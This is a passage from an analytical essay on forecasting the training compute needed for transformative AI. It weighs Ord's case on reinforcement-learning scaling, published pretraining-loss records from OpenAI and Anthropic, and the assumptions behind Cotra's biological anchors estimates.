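### The case that reinforcement learning buys little

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One shows how o1's score on AIME problems rises with RL compute, and the other shows how it rises with inference compute. Ord's argument needs only the approximate slopes. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

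Later models gave similar results. OpenAI's RL curve for o1 and its successor o3 rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increases 10,000-fold. On a chart comparing the two models, the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 had about the same effect as letting o1 use three times as many tokens.

Ord then estimates how much RL compute would match a given increase in pretraining compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies suggest that a model needs about 1,000 times more inference compute to make up for 100 times less training compute. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so matching one GPT step would take about a million times more RL compute.

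The early gains still required little extra compute because RL started from almost nothing. If a tenfold increase takes RL from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, total training compute rises by less than a tenth. Once RL and pretraining are equal, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and after that the total grows almost in proportion to RL. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability after GPT-5 that would need little extra compute.

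Much of what RL had achieved by then also depended on longer answers. Ord compared one of Anthropic's reasoning models with the ordinary model it probably came from. On a set of graduate-level science questions, RL improved the score by 9 percentage points at the same answer length, and longer answers added another 15. On mock AIME problems, the gains were 4 and 45 points. He concludes that future gains will come mostly from inference, which has to be paid for with every use.

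Ord's exchange rate matters for top-down estimates. Going from 10^25 FLOP, roughly his figure for pretraining in that period, to 10^32 means scaling pretraining by seven orders of magnitude. At his exchange rate, getting the same gain from RL would mean scaling RL by 21 orders of magnitude. Even if that rate is badly off, RL of this kind looks like a supplement to pretraining and a very poor substitute for it.

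### The replies, and the evidence of 2026

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from RL come largely from longer answers, but questions Ord's estimate of how steeply performance rises with RL compute. Ord read that slope from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis, and OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny part of the total cost. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, their best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a standard method.

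That objection matters because doubling the slope halves the exponent of the required increase in compute. Ord's factor of 10,000 becomes 100, and his factor of a million becomes 1,000. The seven orders of magnitude of pretraining would correspond to about 10 of RL instead of 21. However, the comparison used an 8-billion-parameter model, and no one outside OpenAI knows whether OpenAI's slope has improved as much. OpenAI's curve also rose over four orders of magnitude, whereas most of the gain in Khatri and colleagues' run came within two, so a slope measured in one setting may not apply in another.

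Epoch AI's other objection is that the inference cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI adds that some of this decline may come from small models that do better on benchmarks than in real use.

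Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by Ryan Greenblatt, points out that a model will use more tokens on a two-day task than on a two-hour one, just as a person would need more hours. Rising inference cost becomes a problem only if AI gets more expensive relative to the human labour it replaces. Greenblatt suspected that this kind of relative cost increase explained little of the progress in 2025, except for results such as the gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

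He illustrated the argument with invented data, but a later analysis on Redwood Research's blog used real records from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. For tasks that a model completes about half the time, successful attempts cost around 3% of what a person would charge, and this share did not rise from one model to the next. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could handle doubled about every three months. Ord had found signs that hourly costs were rising, but according to the analysis, he had divided the budget needed for the longest tasks by the length of a typical one.

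This is good evidence that the cost of inference had not made progress unaffordable. It doesn't settle how much RL contributes, because dollar costs also reflect every other improvement, from better pretraining to cheaper chips. It also focuses on successful attempts, which tend to be cheaper.

In 2026, Microsoft AI reported steady log-linear gains over thousands of RL steps in science, mathematics, and coding with tools, starting from a model trained without reasoning traces. The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME. So RL did not stall at the scale of the first reasoning models. But log-linear gains are what Ord described, since each equal improvement requires multiplying the total compute by the same factor. Frontier models kept improving in 2026, but pretraining improved as well, so their progress can't confirm or refute his exchange rate.

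### A combined law, and what 10^32 FLOP can still mean

Ord asks what happens if developers scale up RL alone. An efficient developer would scale up pretraining as well, and Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, have proposed a law that covers both:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log10 C_RL − log10 C_ref)

R is the share of problems the model solves on the first attempt. L is the pretraining loss of a model with N parameters and T training tokens. The function f converts that loss into a score at a reference RL budget, C_ref, and the function g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, C_RL.

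Shen and colleagues fitted the law to chess, where it was feasible to vary both pretraining and RL. They pretrained transformers of up to a billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then trained them by RL on puzzles, rewarding them only if every move was correct. Pretraining loss closely predicted the score after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at the largest reference budget. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster under RL. The team found the same pattern when they trained a billion-parameter language model on mathematical text.

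This is encouraging for top-down estimates, because if pretraining loss still predicts ability after RL, a forecast based on loss keeps much of its value, though it needs a new conversion from loss to ability. Under the fitted law, the best split also leaves most of the compute for pretraining, with RL's share rising from about 20% to 28% as the total budget grows. Even if RL's share eventually reached half, pretraining would still get 5 × 10^31 of 10^32 FLOP, and that factor of two is small compared with the estimate's uncertainty.

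But Shen and colleagues calculated these shares only for budgets between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP. Their law has no term for inference. It is also log-linear in RL compute, so it must fail before the score passes 100%, and they describe it as a local trend.

The nearest thing to a conversion factor between training and inference compute comes from MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which finds that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. A model trained with 10^31 FLOP could then match one trained with 10^32 if it used about 25 times as much compute per answer. For a model trained with 10^30 FLOP, the factor would be about 630. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would need almost ten orders of magnitude more inference compute, which is not feasible because the gains level off after a certain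 number of tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every inference budget, so training compute remains informative.

Large amounts of inference could also delay the effects of transformative AI. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report, points out that the first human-level systems might need many orders of magnitude more inference compute than weaker ones, and that developers could then run fewer copies. The transformative model in Cotra's framework changes the world by running in many copies. A developer could therefore meet the training requirement years before it could run enough copies to have that effect. The METR data suggest that this delay may be short, at least for tasks like those METR tests.

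Dividing compute between pretraining and RL therefore barely changes an estimate of 10^32 total FLOP, provided that the forecaster still expects ability to follow from pretraining loss. Accounting for inference probably changes the estimate by one or two orders of magnitude, and the forecaster should state how much compute the model may use per task. The estimate would no longer hold if RL produced the decisive abilities in a way that pretraining loss does not predict.

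The evidence on that last possibility is mixed. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, RL on mathematics raised Qwen's first-attempt score on the 2024 AIME from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 90% of the problems and the trained model 83%, which suggests that RL had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, RL raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Shen and colleagues saw both effects in chess. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted a correct move that the model had almost never chosen, and sometimes made a wrong move more likely.

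## Pretraining loss and capability at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022 to 2026

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining losses of their successive models. Both companies had scaled up reinforcement learning during the years covered, so these records are the best evidence yet on whether the ability of frontier models still follows from pretraining loss. Top-down estimates depend on that link because they are made by extrapolating loss and then inferring ability from it.

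### The published figures

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) summarizes a related proposal that each company adopt limits on loss and not cross one until it can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

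OpenAI's record covers 13 base models (models after pretraining but before reinforcement learning), starting with GPT-3.5. The company tested all of them on the same set of internal code, which it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI has since got below 0.8. It also reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

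GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 means that it gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37%. The figure is 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model with a loss of 0.76.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve on 4 December. Anthropic used different data from OpenAI, so readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their levels. Neither company's numbers can go directly into the Hoffmann law either, because its floor of 1.69 describes a data mixture made up mostly of ordinary text.

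### More capability at the same loss

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years later. The one exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning models and other work after pretraining.

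The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures that progress by combining scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for three pairs of OpenAI models with similar losses.

| Earlier model | Later model | ECI, earlier | ECI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 126 | 153 |
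| GPT-4o (May 2024) | o3 (April 2025) | 129 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 138 | 159 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives slightly different scores, 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. In both sets of scores, o3 is about 20 points above GPT-4o, a gain made in 11 months with roughly the same pretraining loss. Before reasoning models, the frontier of the index rose by about 6 points a year, so this gain equals at least three years of progress at the earlier rate.

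Epoch AI dates the change to September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Since then the frontier has risen by 14 points a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had found only a slight departure from the old trend in the first year, but more data made the break clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

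The fourth measure, based on a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2, did not accelerate, but Epoch AI had only a year of earlier data on it, which is not much for detecting a break. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three measures lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* found a similar pattern when it used thousands of public models to map the best performance that developers reliably reach with a given compute budget. That limit has remained stable over time for most tasks, with the notable exception of mathematical reasoning.

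According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Kaplan gives the obvious explanation that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability, as measured by ECI among other things, with almost no change in loss. This is partly true by definition, because OpenAI measures the loss of the base model. Two products built on the same base therefore have the same loss, however different their later training. Writing out a chain of thought doesn't lower the measured loss either. The record is therefore no evidence against the Hoffmann law, which only describes pretraining, but the further step of inferring capability from loss is weak.

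When a requirement is stated as a target loss, the ability a developer gets at that loss therefore keeps rising. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among reasoning models with downloadable weights, the ECI score at a fixed base-model loss rises 52% as fast as the frontier of such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result is about the same whether he measures loss on code, web text or other pretraining data. He isn't sure that it applies to the leading closed models. At OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the share of improvement at fixed loss seems to have been much higher than half.

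The Direct Approach sets its target differently, at the loss where a judge can no longer tell a model's text from a human's. OpenAI's figures suggest that models do important work long before that point, and a mathematician can use a proof even if a judge could tell the model's text from a human's. If losses of 0.68 are attainable on OpenAI's code, the floor is no higher than that, and the model that produced new mathematics at 0.76 was at least 0.08 nats above it. By the Direct Approach's own formula, an ideal judge would identify that model within about 27 tokens of code, and a judge who needs 50 times as much text would do so within about 1,400.

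Pachocki's proposed limits could further weaken the link between pretraining loss and capability. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that companies held back on pretraining would have more reason to push reinforcement learning and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Forecasters could then infer less about capability from loss because developers would be using loss to guide their decisions.

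### The faster fall of 2026

The flat stretch ended in early 2026. In a METR post, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's record. (Ajeya Cotra also wrote the biological anchors report.) On the first line, loss falls by about 0.022 a year. From February 2026 it falls by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. They left out OpenAI's unreleased internal model, which had an even lower loss. Techkoll reports that other ways of fitting the trend give factors from about four to ten.

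The factor depends as much on the slow period as on the fast one. The first line falls by less than 0.1 in total, roughly the drop OpenAI achieved in the single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI's loss declined very little after that step, so the 2026 models are being compared with a nearly flat period. METR makes a related point about Anthropic, whose loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear there, possibly in part because Anthropic's loss had kept declining all along.

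If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, a standard scaling law predicts that the reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly drop gets smaller rather than larger. With effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year and the Hoffmann exponent of 0.154, the reducible loss shrinks by 31% a year. Starting from 0.40 nats, it falls by 0.12 nats in the first year and 0.085 in the second.

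Running the same arithmetic backwards gives the growth in effective compute that would produce each of METR's two slopes. This requires guessing the loss floor for OpenAI's code. In the table, 0.22 is the floor that Luo and colleagues fitted to different code, and the other two values are illustrative. All rows assume the Hoffmann exponent and a loss of 0.90, about that of OpenAI's models before the break.

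| Assumed floor | Growth per year for a fall of 0.022 | Growth per year for a fall of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 1.2-fold | 5.4-fold |
| 0.50 | 1.4-fold | 25-fold |
| 0.65 | 1.8-fold | 570-fold |

Epoch AI estimated that the field's effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2025. If the loss floor is below about 0.39, growth at that rate is enough to explain the fall in loss in 2026. The preceding years look stranger, because OpenAI's base models improved as if effective compute were hardly growing.

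This fits the explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model, code-named Spud, that its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With its problems fixed, OpenAI could apply the improvements it had accumulated and then use the large stock of computing power it had built up. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 are long enough for a training run, which usually takes three or four months. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

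Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses a separate METR investigation of Anthropic. The investigators found that capability there, measured on an internal version of ECI, rose about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. They think AI automation is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted, but the public version of their report omits their reasons and most of the evidence they found most informative.

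Cotra also estimates how much research labour would have to speed up to double the pace of progress. Progress depends partly on growing compute, so better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and in her simple model the speed-up in research labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. She raises this to roughly ten times because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

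By the same rule, a sevenfold speed-up at OpenAI would take about 50 times the research labour, even before allowing for harder problems. AI assistance could hardly have supplied all of that. If AI assistance had been the main cause of the speed-up, we would also expect the break in loss to be clearest at Anthropic, where METR has the strongest evidence of such help, but the break is weaker there than at OpenAI.

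The blogger nostalgebraist doubts even the Anthropic case. In a late-2026 entry in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), he notes that the 2024 acceleration in ECI came from OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's models had an acceleration of about the same size in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, as one would expect if Anthropic had adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

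Better methods could have caused a large fall in loss without help from AI. The start-up Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, an open base model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. But a lower loss on code can also come from a different mix of training data. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) gives the choice of how much code to include as an example of the unglamorous work behind such gains. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's codebase better without necessarily improving at anything else.

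Some of the pattern may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits its test set is small, and that Toby Ord suspects the graph's overall shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz himself doubts this. It is also unclear whether OpenAI corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by about 5%, or 0.045 nats, even if the model predicted the code equally well. That rise would cancel out two years of decline at the earlier rate. It would make the flat period look flatter than it was and so exaggerate the break, but it would not produce the fall from about 0.9 to below 0.8 unless the tokenizer changed again.

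gw's explanation needs the fewest unusual events and agrees with the arithmetic above. It would also make the sevenfold factor a poor basis for extrapolation, because a company can catch up on two lost years only once. The stakes for a forecast in terms of loss are considerable. Starting from 0.76, a model would enter Pachocki's window of 0.70 to 0.68 in five or six months at the faster rate, and in roughly three years at the slower one.

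### No matching break in the capability indices

If loss determines capability, a sevenfold change in how fast loss declines should be visible in what models can do. METR finds no such break in ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the MCI.

Epoch AI's scores show the size of the discrepancy. From early February to the end of July 2026, the highest ECI score rose from 156 to 162, about 13 points a year and almost exactly the trend since 2024. A sevenfold acceleration would have added nearly 50 points. The best models' scores have 90% intervals about six points wide, so half a year of data could hide a modest acceleration, but not one of that size. The arbitrary scale of the index doesn't explain the discrepancy either, because if ability depended on loss alone, a sudden change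 in one would produce a sudden change in the other, even if the relation between them were curved.

In a note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR propose an explanation, which Techkoll describes. They suggest that models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens, and that progress in this can raise benchmark scores without changing the base model's loss. On this account, improvements in the base model and in token use have contributed in different proportions to OpenAI's models over time. Both indices let models use tokens freely. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its research reports.

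The hypothesis also explains the earlier period. OpenAI's models learned to make good use of long answers in 2024 and 2025, while their loss was flat, and loss on a fixed piece of code cannot measure that skill. Progress on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate, which also gives the hypothesis some support, because a model with five attempts and no tools has fewer ways to benefit from extra output.

However, the explanation requires something of a coincidence. For the index to stay on a straight line, progress in the use of tokens must have slowed just as loss began to fall faster, and by about enough to compensate. That might have happened if OpenAI moved people and chips from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, but there is no public evidence that it did. The fall in loss may also have been partly specific to code, or developers may need time to turn a better base model into a better product.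 Researchers could test METR's hypothesis by giving every model the same fixed number of output tokens. If it is correct, capability should then show a break in early 2026 that does not appear in the ordinary indices.

If METR is right, a requirement for transformative AI has to specify both the model's loss and how well it uses output tokens. The law from Shen and colleagues already combines pretraining loss with reinforcement learning, but they fitted it only to small models, and nobody has a similar law for frontier models. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

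### One fall in loss, several causes

Raschka would like OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis. Without those figures, forecasters cannot tell how the fall in loss changes a compute requirement. If the loss floor is 0.50, going from 0.90 to 0.76 takes about 16 times as much effective compute, and at least four different histories could explain that increase.

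- OpenAI used 16 times as much physical compute with the same methods. The scaling curve is as it was, and a requirement of 10^32 FLOP survives. Supply has come closer to it by a little over one order of magnitude.
- OpenAI used the same compute with methods that are 16 times as efficient at every scale. The requirement drops to about 6 × 10^30 FLOP.
- The new methods have a steeper curve. If they gave no gain at 10^22 FLOP on the old curve and a 16-fold gain at 10^26, the gain at 10^32 would be about 1,000, and the requirement would drop to 10^29.
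- The new methods have a lower floor, which voids any target defined as a distance above the old one.

All four would look the same on a plot of loss against date. The actual history is probably a mix of several of them, and the mix may differ between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Magic's announcement is more useful in this respect because it gives both a loss comparison and compute. The run that matched DeepSeek's model used about half of GPT-3's training compute, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Fifty times that is 8 × 10^24, so in the earlier notation f(8 × 10^24) is about 50. Measuring the same gain at several budgets would show whether it grows with scale.

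A large developer could supply the same information from runs it probably makes anyway. Davidson asks AI companies to publish how their new methods perform at the previous year's compute budget, along with the scaling curve for their old methods. Those figures would distinguish the second history from the first.

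## How independent of architecture brain-based estimates are

Brain-based estimates make no use of pretraining loss, so it does not matter to them why OpenAI's loss fell. They depend on current methods in other places. In the neural-network anchors, to which Cotra gives most of her probability, the human brain supplies one number at the start. Nearly everything after that comes from the way engineers built and trained neural networks up to 2020. Her formula is

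training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the amount of experience a person would get through in one second. P is its number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points it needs. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds of experience in each data point.

### From a brain to a training run

The estimate of the brain's speed comes from Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith, who investigated how fast a computer would have to be to run the brain's "software" at normal speed. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives his range as 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Cotra told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the central argument is based on the number of synapses, the junctions between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 of them, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent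 to one to ten FLOP. She settled on about 10^15 FLOP per second. Neurons may also do complicated things internally, but synapses outnumber them by about a thousand to one, so neurons' inner workings would dominate only if each neuron did over a thousand times as much computation as a synapse. Sceptics tend to reply that such an impressive organ must do more computation somewhere, but Carlsmith examined many of the possible sources and found most of them implausible.

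In Open Philanthropy's *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, Carlsmith notes that brain estimates play a different role here than in the older forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI at about the time a computer as fast as the brain became cheap. But someone also has to find a program with human-level ability, and the rest of the calculation estimates how much compute it would take to find one by training.

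Cotra then adjusted for the quality of current designs, because a purely biological number would have been the same in 1980 as in 2020, although AI researchers knew far more in 2020. She thought a transformative model might need only a tenth of the brain's computing power, since it would not have to do everything a brain does. But human artefacts tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than their natural counterparts. Eyes have more resolution than cameras and cost less to make, and leaves capture sunlight less well than solar panels but are much less expensive to manufacture. She also compared AI systems with animals. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, uses about as much computation as a honeybee and seemed to her about as impressive, though Scott Alexander admitted he could not make sense of the comparison. Her median estimate was a model that uses ten times as much computation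 as the brain, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second.

To convert FLOP per second into a parameter count, Cotra started from existing networks, which perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She expected a transformative model to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. This second range again relies on biology, because she based it on how often synapses fire and how fast people read, talk and react. Together the two ranges imply 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She put the centre at 3 × 10^14, or about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, because she thought researchers would try to keep the number of parameters low.

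An ordinary transformer has a much lower ratio. It performs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so at a person's reading speed of about three tokens a second, it performs about 6 FLOP per parameter per second. A transformer running at 10^16 FLOP per second would therefore have about 1.7 × 10^15 parameters and, by Cotra's data rule, would need about four times as much training.

That rule determines how many data points a model needs for its size. Cotra set α at about 0.8, so the data needed grows slightly more slowly than the number of parameters. This was a compromise between the value of 1 suggested by learning theory, the 0.37 or 0.74 measured on language models (depending on the method), and the 1.39 found in a broader study. In a worked example she uses a K of 1,700, which implies about 6 × 10^14 data points for the transformative model. The medians of her final distributions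 imply fewer, roughly 10^14, and the calculations below use that figure.

| Step | Central value | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Brain speed | 10^15 FLOP per second | Biology |
| Model speed | 10^16 FLOP per subjective second | A judgement about the designs of 2020 |
| Parameters | 3 × 10^14 | The compute-to-parameter ratio of existing networks |
| Data points | About 10^14 | Scaling laws fitted to existing networks |
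| Effective horizon | 32 seconds, 9 hours or 1 year | A guess about the training task, with animal generation times as a guide to the longest |
| Training compute | 10^31, 3 × 10^34 or 10^38 FLOP | Roughly the product of speed, data points and horizon |

The compute requirement rises with nearly the square of the brain's speed, because a faster model also has more parameters and so needs more data. If the true speed is ten times higher, the requirement is about 60 times higher. Varying the speed alone across Carlsmith's range therefore moves the short-horizon median from about 3 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^34 FLOP. Estimating the brain's speed does not depend on the transformer, but it is one of the most uncertain steps in the calculation.

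### What the other anchors assume instead

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain performs in its first billion seconds, or about 32 years, so it uses no parameter count, data scaling rule or horizon length. At 10^15 FLOP per second, the total is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra then multiplied the median by 1,000, and many of her reasons came from machine learning. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft play. She added that babies may be born with some grasp of faces, objects and language, and that manufacturing an artefact tends to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as growing its natural counterpart.

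She also made an economic correction to all her anchors, and it affects this one most. If 10^23 FLOP had been enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, so she ruled out anything below that and discounted everything up to 10^27. This raised the lifetime median to 10^28 FLOP, and she gave the anchor a weight of 5%. The largest training run of 2023, at about 10^25 FLOP, used ten times the raw lifetime figure and did not produce transformative AI. That result reflects how inefficiently the model learned, and a method that learned as well as a child might not need the factor of 1,000.

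For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by the computation all animal brains together performed per second. She treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm. About 10^21 worms at 10,000 FLOP per second each perform 10^25 FLOP per second, which gives a total of 10^41 FLOP. She used this total as the median without adjusting it for current methods. The only assumption about AI is that researchers could search for intelligence at least as efficiently as natural selection did.

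Cotra thinks researchers could do much better than evolution. AlphaStar plays a complicated game at a professional level, yet its entire training took less computation than animal brains performed in a single second of evolution. Evolution also used far larger populations than a designer would need, and its signals of success were noisy. However, the evolution total leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in, which would raise it. *Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* raises a more basic problem, which is that nobody knows how to specify a set of architectures that contains one capable of general intelligence and that a computer could search efficiently. Researchers may not have such a set to work with, as evolution did.

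The genome anchor sounds just as biological, but it relies on machine-learning assumptions about as much as the neural-network anchors do. Cotra sets the number of parameters to 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome, and keeps the model's speed and the data rule from the main calculation. With horizons of 1 to 32 years, the median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Such a model would perform about 13 million FLOP per parameter per second, compared with about 30 in the main calculation. No existing network resembles it, so there is little reason to expect a data rule fitted to ordinary networks to hold.

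She doubted that anyone could design such a compact model soon, because if smaller parameter counts worked, researchers would already be using them. She found it more plausible that the genome's size indicates how many long-horizon data points an ordinary network needs. The mouse is a problem for this version too, because its genome is about as large as a human's. On this view, a model that could learn new video games as fast as a person should have cost a little over $2 million to train in 2020. Several groups had tried to build models that learn quickly, but none of their models had learned that fast.

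| Anchor | Contribution from machine learning | Main assumption | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | None in the median | Researchers search as efficiently as natural selection | 10^41 | 10% |
| Lifetime | A factor of about 1,000 | Models learn almost as efficiently as children | 10^28 | 5% |
| Genome | Model speed and the data rule | A tiny, very compute-heavy network scales like an ordinary one | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
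| Neural network | Everything after brain speed | A brain-sized network trains like a large network of 2020 | 10^31 to 10^38 | 65% |

The two anchors that rely least on machine learning together get 15% of the weight, and their raw figures are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Replacing measurements of existing networks with an assumption about learning efficiency makes the estimate less dependent on the transformer, but leaves the forecaster with very little idea of how much compute a new method would need.

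### Models that use only some of their parameters

Some architectures can increase a model's parameter count without a proportional increase in compute. Cotra mentions a 2020 example, Google's mixture-of-experts model GShard. Such a model can have very many parameters and still use moderate compute per token.

A transformative model that runs at 10^16 FLOP per second but uses only a twentieth of its parameters for any token would have 20 times as many parameters as Cotra assumed. If all of them count in the rule that estimates training data from parameter count, the model needs 11 times as much data, and the short-horizon median rises from 10^31 to about 10^32 FLOP. The median doesn't change if only the active parameters count. The rule was fitted to networks that use every parameter at every step, so it can't be used to determine which count is right.

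Neither figure accounts for any advantage the design has over ordinary transformers. Published comparisons put that advantage at 2 to 20 times at the compute levels tested, which would lower the requirement. So this change could move the estimate by about one order of magnitude in either direction. Looped transformers shift the ratio of parameters to computation the other way. Four passes through each layer would cut the parameter count to a quarter at the same speed, and by Cotra's rule the data requirement would fall to a third.

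These corrections are modest, and a forecaster could make most of them from a description of the model. Hybrids that swap some attention for recurrent layers need even smaller ones. Feedforward, convolutional and recurrent networks and transformers all use a roughly fixed number of FLOP per parameter as they grow, so the calculation does not depend on attention.

### The Chinchilla correction

Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 correction, which favoured smaller models trained on more data, also changes Cotra's data rule. Data should grow about as fast as model size, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so her exponent rises from 0.8 to about 1. A model of 3 × 10^14 parameters would then need 6 × 10^15 tokens, about 60 times as many data points as her medians imply, and the short-horizon requirement would become 6 × 10^32 FLOP.

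The exact factor depends on the fit. Under the exponents Hoffmann and colleagues published, data should grow somewhat faster than model size, and the best amount for a model this large is about 2 × 10^17 tokens, which would raise the requirement about 2,000-fold. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit gives about 4 × 10^15 tokens, a 40-fold rise.

The correction raises the brain-based estimate, even though it reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss and so lowers a top-down estimate. The brain-based calculation bases the model's size on the brain, so the correction can only change how long the model trains.

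The compute estimate need not rise if the model can be smaller. A network that has trained on enough data is more capable than an undertrained one of the same size, so a smaller one should do the same work. If total compute stays at the old level and data follows the new rule, the model would be nearly eight times smaller and run at about 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second, close to the brain's estimated speed. The old estimate therefore stands if better training removes the need for most of the tenfold allowance that Cotra made for the poor designs of 2020, and it rises up to 60-fold if better training doesn't reduce the model size needed at all.

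I would not put much weight on either end, but the case shows that the steps of the formula are not independent. A forecaster who updates the data rule but keeps the old comparison with bees is combining 2022 training methods with a judgement about 2020 models.

### Long tasks and the effective horizon

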